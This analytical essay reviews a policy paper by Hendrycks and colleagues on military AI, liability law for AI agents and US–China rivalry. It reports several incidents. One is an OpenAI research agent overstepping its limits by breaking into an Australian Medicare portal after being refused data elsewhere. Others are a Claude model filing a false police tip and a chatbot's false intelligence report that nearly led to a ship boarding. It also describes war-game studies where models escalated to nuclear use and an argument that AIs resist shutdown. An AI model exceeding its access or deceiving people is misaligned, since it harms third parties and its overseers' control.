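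China is pursuing the same technologies. Its military has written for years about "intelligentised" warfare and can draw on the world's largest commercial drone industry, which includes the company DJI. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed submarines and combat aircraft. Reuters reported the following month that Chinese military procurement notices increasingly named models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Researchers in Xi'an said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they estimated would take human planners 48 hours. This comparison doesn't show whether the system's assessments are good.

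### The dispute with Anthropic

Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model that the Pentagon allowed on classified systems. Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would accept only the limits set by law. When talks failed, Trump ordered the government to stop using Claude, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) explained that this meant contractors could not use Anthropic's models for military work.

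The military used Claude in the opening attack of the war with Iran, the day after Trump ordered the ban, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. By September, the Pentagon expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

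In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

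The Pentagon has a reasonable point about reliability, since a commander can't plan around a system whose maker might object halfway through a war. Its position on autonomous weapons is also closer to the paper's than Anthropic's is, because Hendrycks and colleagues would let machines carry out minor engagements without a person approving each one. They care most about human approval for escalation, which neither of Anthropic's two limits addressed. Yet an internal memo hinted that the military was using Anthropic's technology in nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*. A mistake could escalate furthest in those areas.

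A supplier's terms would be a poor safeguard for deterrence even if the courts had sided with Anthropic. Beijing cannot inspect a contract between an American company and the Pentagon, and this one lasted only until the government found other suppliers. A limit in law, or in an agreement with China, would at least remain in force after a change of contractor. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached one such agreement in November 2024, affirming that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It has no means of verification and covers only that decision.

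### The report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after receiving an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft had already taken off when officials rechecked the intelligence and discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

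*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how the error spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and gave the wrong answer. The analyst had AI rewrite this answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, which made it look like ordinary, checked intelligence. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

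Accounts differ over who noticed the problem. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at the command with finding that AI had produced the report, while Schuler credits officials who went back to the intelligence. The difference matters for designing safeguards, because in Schuler's account the review system worked, while in the Post's the right person may simply have spoken up in time.

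One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The first claim seems well supported, but the second is harder to judge. In 1993 American intelligence, without any help from AI, wrongly concluded that a Chinese ship called the Yinhe was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The American navy shadowed it for weeks, inspectors in Saudi Arabia found nothing, and China was furious but did not fight. An armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous, but it would probably still have left both governments several chances to step back.

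### What a human check can catch

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the near miss happened under direct human supervision. People asked the question, sent out the report, planned the operation and presumably would have approved the boarding, but the operation stopped because somebody went back to the sources. Hendrycks and colleagues want explicit approval for escalatory acts like this boarding, but under that rule alone, an officer could have approved it in good faith on false evidence.

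Repeated checks work much better when each person examines the raw intelligence independently. Suppose AI tools help analysts produce 1,000 alarming reports a year, 20 of them false. If three people each check the raw intelligence and each catch 80% of the errors, about one false report gets past all of them every six years. If only the analyst sees the raw intelligence, and the other two read a polished summary and catch 10% each, about three get through every year. With ten times as many reports, even three independent checks of the raw intelligence would miss more than one false report a year.

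There is some evidence that people check AI's work less than they should. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people using chatbots spent less and less time checking the answers and sometimes followed ones they knew to be wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Military analysts have more training than most users, but Schuler notes that different parts of the military use different systems and have no single standard for verifying AI output.

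The bombing of Iran raised the same problem at a larger scale. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. One American missile struck an elementary school and killed more than 150 people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and others attributed the mistake to people. According to Military Times, sources briefed on the early findings said the target coordinates came from old intelligence that did not show the school. The inquiries that followed centred on whether a human had verified the coordinates. If proper verification took two hours per target, 1,000 targets would need 250 people each working an eight-hour shift. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence,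 but he also called targeting a "moribund" career field that the military had neglected for two decades.

Neither case was a flash war. The ship could not get away quickly, so officials had hours to look again, whereas two drone swarms could fire on each other within seconds. In the 2010 crash, prices began to recover after the exchange's computers, not a trader, paused trading in an important contract for five seconds. Weapons could have similar automatic pauses, for example by holding fire after a first clash until a person reviewed it. But the exchange could impose its pause on every trader at once, while two hostile armed forces have no common operator, and either would fear that the other would keep shooting. Human approval for serious escalation is still worth having, but it works best for decisions that would take hours anyway and worst when fighting escalates within seconds.

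### Language models in war games

Staff who use chatbots for intelligence work may also ask them what to do next. Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises, and most of the results are worrying.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had one model at a time play all eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three starting situations, for 150 games in total. All five models escalated at some point, even when the game began peacefully, and the countries they played tended to build up arms against each other. Nuclear strikes were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

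*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared how language models and 214 national security experts responded to a fictional crisis between America and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed on particular actions, and they varied with the model and the instructions. When the researchers had a model simulate a discussion among several advisers, the advisers agreed far too easily, so a commander who asked a chatbot for a range of opinions might get the same opinion repeated.

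In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model gave in to its opponent. GPT-5.2 mostly held back when a game had no fixed end, but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

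Payne's results cast doubt on a strategy that depends on credible threats. In his games, threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides believed each other. A crisis over a suspected bid for superintelligence would also have a deadline, because the threat of sabotage loses its value once the project succeeds. However, 21 games are a small sample, and laboratories have since replaced the models he tested. A simulated leader also has no population to protect. No government is known to let a language model decide on war, so the more realistic danger is that tired staff will ask one for options and get a list that omits backing down.

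### Submarines, launchers and missile defence

Military measures can affect nuclear deterrence, mutual assured AI malfunction, both or neither.

| Measure | Effect on nuclear deterrence | Effect on threats against AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range drones | Slight | Slight |
| Chatbots for office work | Slight | Slight |
| AI in command and control | More chance of acting on an error | More chance of acting on an error |
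| Tracking submarines and mobile launchers | Makes retaliation less certain | Little direct effect |
| Missile defence | Makes retaliation less certain | Protects data centres from missiles |
| Cyber offence | Dangerous if it reaches nuclear command | Provides the main means of sabotage |

Hendrycks and colleagues' list of superweapons includes submarine sensors, missile shields, and AI that locates every mobile missile launcher. They don't recommend building any of these. But AI for command and control overlaps with launcher tracking, because software that finds tanks in satellite images can also be trained to find the lorries that carry nuclear missiles.

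Tracking and missile defence are more dangerous together than apart. Suppose a country has 100 missiles hidden on submarines and lorries, and a rival strikes the missiles first. The table shows how many, on average, would then get through the rival's defences in retaliation.

| Missiles the attacker finds and destroys | No missile defence | Defence stops half | Defence stops 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
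| 50% | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Against all 100 missiles, a defence that stopped 90% would let ten through, far too many for any government to accept. If a first strike had already destroyed 90 of them, the same defence would let through one on average, with about a 35% chance of letting none through. An imperfect shield is therefore much more useful to a country that strikes first, and its rivals will see it that way even if it has no plan to strike first.

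America is now building Golden Dome, a large missile-defence system that Trump ordered in January 2025, more than two decades after America left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He has put its cost at $175 billion. The system would include interceptors in orbit, but because they keep moving, only a few would be near any one launch site at the right moment. The American Physical Society, the main association of American physicists, estimated in 2025 that stopping ten North Korean missiles launched together would take about 16,000 of these interceptors. China and Russia jointly called the project deeply destabilising, though each could probably overwhelm it for years to come.

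China can respond by building more missiles. If 90% of its hidden missiles were tracked and destroyed, and 90% of the rest were intercepted, it would need 1,000 to get ten through. It could also plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicated an attack, which would cost much less but leave much less time to discover a false alarm. One reason to worry more about better tracking than about a missile shield is that it could arrive through a software update that no rival noticed. A shield takes years to build in full view, so rivals have time to prepare.

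Missile defence would weaken the strategy in another way that the paper does not discuss. The last resort among the threatened forms of sabotage is a missile strike on data centres, and Golden Dome is meant to stop conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. A government that could shoot down those missiles would have less reason to fear a rival's threat to strike. Golden Dome is probably the current American military programme that is hardest to reconcile with mutual assured AI malfunction.

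### The three uses of cyber offence

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss cyberattacks in every part of their argument. They recommend AI-assisted cyberattacks as a way to strengthen a country's armed forces. They also expect cyberattacks to be one of the main tools for stopping a dangerous AI project, and they class preparing them as a tame (well-defined) problem. The superweapons they fear include an AI cyberweapon that could "suddenly and comprehensively" destroy a country's critical infrastructure. The same research team could be working on all three at once.

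The threat to sabotage AI projects is difficult to keep narrow. For sabotage to deter, Beijing has to believe that America could disrupt a Chinese project. But the same skills could shut down a Chinese port or power grid, so each improvement that makes the threat more believable also brings the feared superweapon closer. America faces the same kind of threat from China. American agencies say that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, has infiltrated American power, water and transport networks, apparently to prepare for a crisis. American officials who find such an intrusion can't tell whether it is meant to deter them, to support an invasion of Taiwan or to strike first.

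Cyber offence spreads more quickly than missile defence. Schuler reports that Anthropic stopped an Iran-linked actor that had used Claude to track American naval forces from public information and to research weaknesses in ships' communications equipment. A country that invests in hacking to keep its lead may find that weaker opponents get much of the benefit from commercial models.

Accidental attacks are another risk. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, apparently without being told to. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the incident raised the prospect of hostile acts "without a political decision behind them". Australia is an American ally and could wait for an explanation. If an American AI agent did the same to a Chinese laboratory that was close to automating its research, officials in Beijing would have good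 reason to think that American sabotage had begun, and would find a truthful denial hard to believe.

Governments could reduce some of this risk by promising not to hack each other's nuclear command networks, even for espionage, because a defender who finds an intruder there cannot assume it is only spying. They could also keep the teams that prepare to sabotage AI projects separate from the rest of the military, under separate orders. Both promises would be hard to verify, but the first is more plausible because each side loses badly if the other wrongly concludes that its own nuclear forces are about to stop working.

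The Pentagon could test fairly cheaply how well its human checks work. It could insert false reports into exercises, some polished by AI and some labelled with their sources, and give officers either ten minutes or six hours to decide whether to act. If labels and a required review of the raw intelligence prevented nearly all errors when officers had ten minutes, the paper's rule of human approval would deserve more trust than the ship incident suggests. If they worked only when officers had six hours, fast weapons would also need automatic pauses.

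Changes in China's nuclear forces would provide the best evidence on the other measures. If China put more missiles on alert, or moved further towards launching on warning, as American tracking and missile defence improved, those programmes would be straining deterrence whatever their purpose. If it responded in the same way to large purchases of short-range drones, which can't threaten its missiles, the distinction between safe and dangerous military competition would be much less useful than Hendrycks and colleagues hope.

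## Whether laws for AI agents make a country more competitive

A business that deals with an AI agent online may not know who runs it or how it has behaved before. Hendrycks and colleagues expect large numbers of agents to handle money, sensitive information and contracts, and they worry that people harmed by one will struggle to get compensation. They would extend existing law to agents, but lightly enough to avoid slowing the economy. Unlike building chip factories or drones, this measure restricts the industry it is meant to strengthen, so the claim that it makes a country more competitive needs more justification.

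### The duties and the identifier

An agent would owe the public reasonable care, which means avoiding foreseeable harm as a sensible person in the same position would. Only harms the law already recognises, such as injury or theft, would count, so causing offence would not. What is reasonable depends on the situation, so an agent might discuss a weapons material in detail with a verified professional but refuse a stranger who asked the same question.

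The duty not to lie is stricter than the law for people, who can legally lie to one another most of the time. Even in casual conversation, agents would have to meet a standard close to the rules on perjury and fraud, though they could always decline to answer. Hendrycks and colleagues think this restriction harms free speech less when it applies to machines, and that researchers can test an AI for lying more easily than they can test a person.

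Agents would also owe loyalty to their principals, which means putting their principals' interests first and telling them enough to give informed consent. A shopping agent that chose whichever shop paid its maker the highest commission would break this duty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer scientists have thought hard about making agents do what users want and no more, but much less about loyalty or the outsiders an agent deals with. Loyalty may cost the industry more than the other duties, because a company that gives an agent away usually hopes to earn money from advertisers or shops.

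Each agent would carry a unique identifier tying it to a legal entity backed by people, rather than only by other AI agents. By custom, agents would refuse to trade with any agent that lacked such an identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifiers for single instances, such as one chat session. It compares them to aircraft identifiers, which pick out one Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other aircraft of the same type. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), identifiers could also link an agent to the helper agents it starts, and let a bank or regulator act against the particular agent doing harm.

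An identifier could also help criminals find an agent's owner. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests a registrar that confirms an identified legal person stands behind the agent without naming that person. A victim could presumably ask a court to order the registrar to disclose the name.

Hendrycks and colleagues add several services that companies could sell to make agents easier to trust. Each has an obvious weakness.

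| Service | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Pays victims in return for a premium | One flaw in a popular model could cause thousands of claims at once |
| Action firewall | Blocks actions outside set limits | Strict limits also block useful work |
| Human oversight | A person approves important decisions | Too slow for large numbers of agents |
| Reputation records | List an agent's past conduct | The next version of the model may behave differently |
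| Collateral | The agent's side loses a deposit if it cheats | The deposit may have to be large |
| Mediation | An impartial body settles disputes | Both sides have to accept its decisions |

The deposit must be larger when victims notice cheating less often. If cheating would gain $1,000 and victims detect one case in five, the deposit must exceed $5,000 to make cheating unprofitable.

### Why the paper targets the act

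In July 2026 Anthropic ran an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the public tip form. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), a report on a blog that tracks AI incidents. The website marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

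Pennsylvania makes it an offence to pretend to give police information about a crime when you know you have none. A person who sent that tip could be guilty. But nobody at Anthropic knew about it when it happened, and a court would have great trouble deciding what the model knew. Much of criminal law requires a guilty mind (*mens rea*) as well as a forbidden act (*actus reus*). Hendrycks and colleagues would make sure that agents do not carry out the act, whether or not they have a guilty mind.

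The rule works well for false tips and break-ins, but less well where intention makes an act wrong. An agent that buys shares just before their price jumps may have been lucky or may have used inside information. The duty not to lie also still depends on a mental state, because it covers only statements the agent knows to be false. Researchers can partly get round this with MASK, a test that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025. They ask a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then check whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. This is practical in a laboratory, but harder in a lawsuit about one sentence that a model wrote months earlier.

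The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin also treat AI systems as risky agents without intentions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites them but warns against applying agency law directly to software. It proposes using that law instead as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be legal agents under common law.

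In practice, then, an agent's duties have to fall on the people who build or use it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, since they do not want agents to be accountable. They would presume a developer partly responsible when someone maliciously uses its AI to do serious harm. It is less clear how developers and users should split the cost of an ordinary accident, which is what an insurer would most need to know.

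### Agents that obey the law by design

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives three reasons why punishing an agent may not work. Developers may not want to build in penalties that lose their agents business, people may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are, and an agent's motives may be so unlike a person's that threats do not deter it. On this view, it would be better to design agents that treat the law as a reason to act and would obey it even without sanctions.

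*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, makes a proposal of this kind. AI agents would refuse to act illegally even when doing so would benefit their principals, as a lawyer should refuse a client's request to shred evidence. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the law of agency has always assumed that agents will refuse, because otherwise principals could profit from their agents' crimes.

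The false tip slightly strengthens the case for such laws. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not thought to forbid submitting forms. A model that cared about the law against false reports would not have needed that instruction. Developers do not yet know how to make a model care about the law reliably, or how to tell whether it does or is only behaving well during tests. An agent that obeys every law would also obey bad ones, so it would help with censorship in an authoritarian country.

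### Whether to postpone AI rights

Hendrycks and colleagues would not give AI systems rights for the foreseeable future. Raising a person takes decades, while a company can copy an AI in seconds, so AIs with property and votes could soon outnumber people. If a million AIs doubled every month, they would pass the human population in 14 months. The supply of chips would limit this growth. If each AI needed eight H100-equivalents, the roughly 40 million running in late 2026 would support only five million AIs, although many smaller models can share a single chip. Hendrycks and colleagues add that intelligence does not guarantee morality and that nobody is likely to establish soon whether AIs are conscious. They prefer to wait because governments could hardly withdraw rights after granting them.

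Peter Salib, whose proposed deal with China was discussed earlier, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued the opposite in 2024. They argued that a capable AI with its own goals has little to lose by resisting if people can switch it off or retrain it whenever they like and it can own nothing. Rights to own property, make contracts and sue would give it something to gain from peaceful trade, and AIs could have these rights without being given a vote.

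*How to Count AIs* (2026) applies a similar idea to liability. It distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with stable goals. The kind of identifier that Hendrycks and colleagues want gives only thin identity. For thick identity, *How to Count AIs* proposes an "algorithmic corporation" that could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The reasoning is roughly that a corporation that let careless AIs act for it would lose its money in lawsuits, and the surviving corporations would be coherent enough to respond to the threat of being sued.

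Algorithmic corporations could alarm people worried about losing control of AI, because a market would select AIs that are good at pursuing their own goals and keeping their own money. Hendrycks has warned since 2023 that natural selection favours AIs over humans. The dispute depends largely on whether such AIs will exist regardless of the law. If they will, owning property might give them a reason to cooperate, but if AIs would otherwise remain tools, algorithmic corporations could help create the problem they are meant to manage. Waiting seems sensible for now, since a government can grant property rights later far more easily than it can take them back.

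### The Medicare break-in

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

Early on 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then turned to the statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

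OpenAI had built the agent, was running it and was also its principal, so nobody had to divide the blame. Commercial cases will often be harder. If a consultancy had rented the agent, the two companies could have disputed whether the consultancy's instructions or OpenAI's training was at fault.

The agent plainly broke the duty of reasonable care, because a sensible researcher who had been refused by one institution would not break into another's server. It also seems to have failed to keep its principal informed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. It is less clear whether the agent was disloyal, since it was pursuing OpenAI's task, though more aggressively than OpenAI wanted. Nothing in the published account suggests that it lied.

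Australian taxpayers have so far paid much of the cost of the breach, because government staff had to investigate it and fix the portal. The Guardian reported that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Taylor's *Humans or robots?* (2026) quotes a lawyer, Avinash Singh, as saying that no Australian offence covers harm an AI causes without human intent or negligence. If the law made OpenAI liable for its agent's lack of care, Services Australia could claim its costs without proving that anyone at the company meant to do wrong.

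An identifier would not have prevented the break-in. The portal accepted the agent's commands without requiring a password, so it would not have required an identifier either. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* concedes that services may find it hard to require identifiers if not all their visitors are agents, and almost every public website has human visitors.

An agent identifier might have saved time after the break-in. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after its own team first recorded it. The message went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work inside one organisation, from global ones, which anyone on the internet can use. Australian officials could have learned whom to call from a global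 identifier in the portal's records, but only once they had noticed the intrusion.

An action firewall would probably have helped more, by stopping the agent from sending commands to outside servers. Human reviewers could not have kept up, because reading a billion runs at one minute each would take more than 9,000 working years.

The case also shows a gap in the proposal. An agent would have to inform its principal, but none of the three duties would require the principal to warn the victim. After OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki in a separate incident, the company argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to Fortune (2026). Australia now plans to write such a standard. Its government is considering rapid notification of incidents as one of six obligations for AI companies, and may create an offence for developers who fail to take reasonable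 steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

### Whether clear liability speeds adoption

Suppose an agent saves a company $100,000 a year and has a 1% chance each year of doing $2 million of harm to other people. The expected harm is $20,000 a year, so using the agent is worthwhile overall. If the law clearly makes the company pay for the harm, and an insurer charges $30,000 a year to cover the risk, the company still gains $70,000 and adopts the agent. If the law is unclear, a small company may not use the agent, because one bad case could bankrupt it. If the company never has to pay, it will use even an agent that saves it $10,000 and does $20,000 of expected harm.

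Clear liability should therefore speed up useful adoption and slow down harmful adoption, provided someone can price the risk. If the insurer could not judge the agent and asked for $120,000 to be safe, clear liability would stop useful adoption too.

Surveys give the economic claim some support. In a survey that the European Commission used in 2022 to justify new liability rules, 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability for damage as an obstacle, making it the external obstacle they named most often. Some of those companies may have wanted clear rules, while others may have wanted to avoid paying for damage. But the Deloitte survey that Jackson cites found that many companies have not waited for the law.

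In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary corporate policies. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, has offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI. Meanwhile, smaller specialists have started to sell separate cover for AI. Armilla offers it through the Lloyd's market in London, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties its cover to a safety standard for agents. This looks like the beginning of a proper market, though it is small so far.

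Insurers mainly fear that many agents will fail together. If 10,000 companies use the agent described above and failures are independent, about 100 companies a year will make a claim, costing $200 million in total, and the number will seldom fall outside 80 to 120. If they all use the same model and a single flaw affects every copy, the average annual cost is the same, but insurers would owe $20 billion at once about once a century, which few could survive. Identifiers and incident reports would help insurers learn how often agents fail, but would not make the failures independent.

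Earlier technologies suggest that liability helps in moderation. In 1957 private insurers would cover at most $60 million for a nuclear reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without more coverage, so Congress capped their liability and promised up to $500 million of public money. From 1970 American law limited a customer's loss from a stolen credit card to $50, which gave banks a strong reason to detect fraud and customers less to fear. Small aircraft are the usual example of too much liability. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, largely blaming lawsuits, and restarted after a 1994 law barred most claims over planes more than 18 years old.

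The economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found a similar pattern across American manufacturing in 1993. Low or moderate liability costs went with more innovation, and very high costs with less. For ordinary losses, the light rules that Hendrycks and colleagues favour would probably keep costs in the range that went with more innovation. If a failure affected thousands of companies, governments might need to cap liability or set up a public fund, as they did for nuclear reactors, but a cap would give developers less reason to guard against the worst accidents.

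### The law in December 2026

| Place | Rules that already reach agents | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | A 2000 law recognises contracts made through software agents, and general bans on fraud and deceptive trade apply | No duties written for agents |
| American states | 49 states have similar contract rules, and California bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously | Rules differ between states |
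| European Union | Companies have to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and new product rules cover defective software sold from 9 December 2026 | The product rules compensate individuals, not businesses or public agencies |
| China | Providers answer for content their AI generates, and have to embed their name or a code in it | The codes identify content, not actions |
| Australia | Ordinary negligence and computer-crime law | Crimes generally need human intent or negligence |

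None of these rules imposes the full set of duties in the paper. Courts have also reached different results even on the basic question of whether a company is bound by what its chatbot tells a customer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A court in Hangzhou later dismissed a claim by a user to whom a chatbot had promised 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong. It held that the AI was not a legal person and that its promise did not bind the company.

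California also requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Its definition of these incidents focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in like the one in Australia would probably not count.

Technical standards may arrive before laws. In February 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, began an initiative on AI agents that includes how they identify themselves and prove what they are authorised to do. In 2025 Visa, Mastercard and Google each introduced ways for an agent to show a shop that a customer had authorised a purchase. Shops want to be paid, so identifiers may spread in commerce without any legal duty, but the operators of a public statistics portal don't have the same power to demand them.

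In Washington the main dispute has been over whether states may regulate AI at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an order setting up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and the White House asked Congress for an override in its legislative framework of March 2026.

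Replacing 50 sets of state rules with one could make American companies more competitive, since a small firm could sell an agent nationwide without hiring lawyers in every state. But if a federal law removed state AI laws without imposing federal duties in their place, disputes would fall under ordinary negligence law, which states also make and which has few rules specific to agents. Companies would have fewer rules to follow, but they might be no better able to predict what they would have to pay in damages.

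### What agent law means for the race

Chinese planners have little to fear from an American law that requires shopping agents to be loyal to their users. If the law speeds up the agents' adoption, America will grow richer and buy more chips, but the law itself doesn't give any country a new weapon, and a rival could copy it.

A law requiring tamper-evident records of AI agents' instructions might make mutual assured AI malfunction slightly safer. If an American agent broke into a Chinese laboratory by accident, the record could help show that nobody had ordered the attack. But it would need to reach Beijing within hours, and a government planning real sabotage could forge one. Chinese officials would probably trust the record only if an independent registrar had kept a copy.

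Agent law could also restrain an intelligence recursion from inside a country. The AI researchers would be agents of the laboratory and would have to keep people reasonably informed. Ten thousand AIs working at 100 times human speed could hardly do that meaningfully, so a court that took the duty seriously might force the laboratory to slow down. A government that wanted a recursion would therefore try to exempt research inside laboratories.

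Governments have already begun to treat liability as something they can give up. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. European leaders were then calling for simpler rules to help their industry compete. In America, the AI Action Plan expresses caution about liability, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund left agent law out of its recommendations to the administration. Timing encourages this, because developers feel the cost of a new duty within months, while trust and cheaper insurance may take years. A government that thinks it is six months ahead may not want to wait.

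Australia is moving the other way, with a new offence that would be the first of its kind in the world, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. But Australia has suffered a public incident, and because it has no leading AI developer, most of the cost would fall on American companies. Even so, The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) describes the Australian government as trying to punish poor safety without discouraging investment.

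The fear of falling behind is a good reason to drop laws for AI agents only if those laws slow adoption. If they speed it up, a government that dropped them would make its country less competitive, whatever its rivals did. Governments will probably keep identifiers and contract rules in either case, because businesses want them, but they are much more likely to drop liability for careless agents.

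American states could provide much of the evidence if Congress leaves their laws in place. Researchers could compare companies in California, where defendants cannot escape blame by arguing that an AI acted autonomously, with similar companies in states that have no such rule. If the Californian companies adopted agents at least as fast and paid no more for insurance, the claim that such laws make a country more competitive would look sound. If they adopted agents more slowly and had just as many accidents, the law would have slowed adoption with little benefit. Insurers could help by publishing how many claims agents cause and how often a single flaw leads to many claims.

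## How China has answered American measures

American restraint would slow the race only to the extent that Chinese programmes respond to American ones. If they do, they should start or grow soon after American moves, and Chinese officials should cite those moves as the reason. If China is instead pursuing its own ambitions, its plans should predate the American moves, and its programmes should grow at much the same rate whatever the United States does.

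Officials in Beijing can blame Washington for a programme they wanted anyway, so their stated reasons should be treated with some caution. An old plan can also speed up after a shock, so changes in its pace matter as much as its starting date.

### Twelve years of moves

| Date | American move | Chinese move | Reason given in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | | Chip development guidelines, then the first state chip fund | Chips support growth and national security |
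| May 2015 | | Made in China 2025, an industrial plan | Pressure from rich countries that are reindustrialising and from cheaper developing ones |
| July 2017 | | Plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 | AI is a new focus of international competition |
| 2018 to 2020 | Restrictions on the telecoms firms ZTE and Huawei, and pressure to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China | Second chip fund | Xi Jinping, in 2018: protectionism is forcing China to rely on itself |
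| October 2022 | Controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools | Complaint to the World Trade Organization, then limits on exports of gallium and germanium | Xi, in March 2023: American-led containment. For the minerals, national security |
| May 2024 | Tighter controls the previous October | Third chip fund | More capital for the whole chip supply chain |
| December 2024 | Controls on about 140 more companies | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to America, a day later | National security, and American abuse of export controls |
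| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Proposal for a world AI cooperation body three days later, then the "AI Plus" programme in August | AI should not become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies |
| March 2026 | | Five-year plan with "extraordinary measures" for chips | Self-reliance as protectionism rises |
| October and November 2026 | Ban on Chinese AI in civilian agencies, and limits on renting chips abroad | Protests and a threat of countermeasures | American "economic coercion" |

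China's ambition to lead the chip industry predates the main American controls. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China had set out in 2014 to lead every major part of the industry by 2030. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) traces the effort to the founding of China's two largest contract chipmakers in the 1990s and 2000. The Made in China 2025 plan aimed for the country to supply 70% of its own core components and materials within ten years. When American officials attacked the plan in 2018, Chinese leaders stopped using the name but kept most of the policy.

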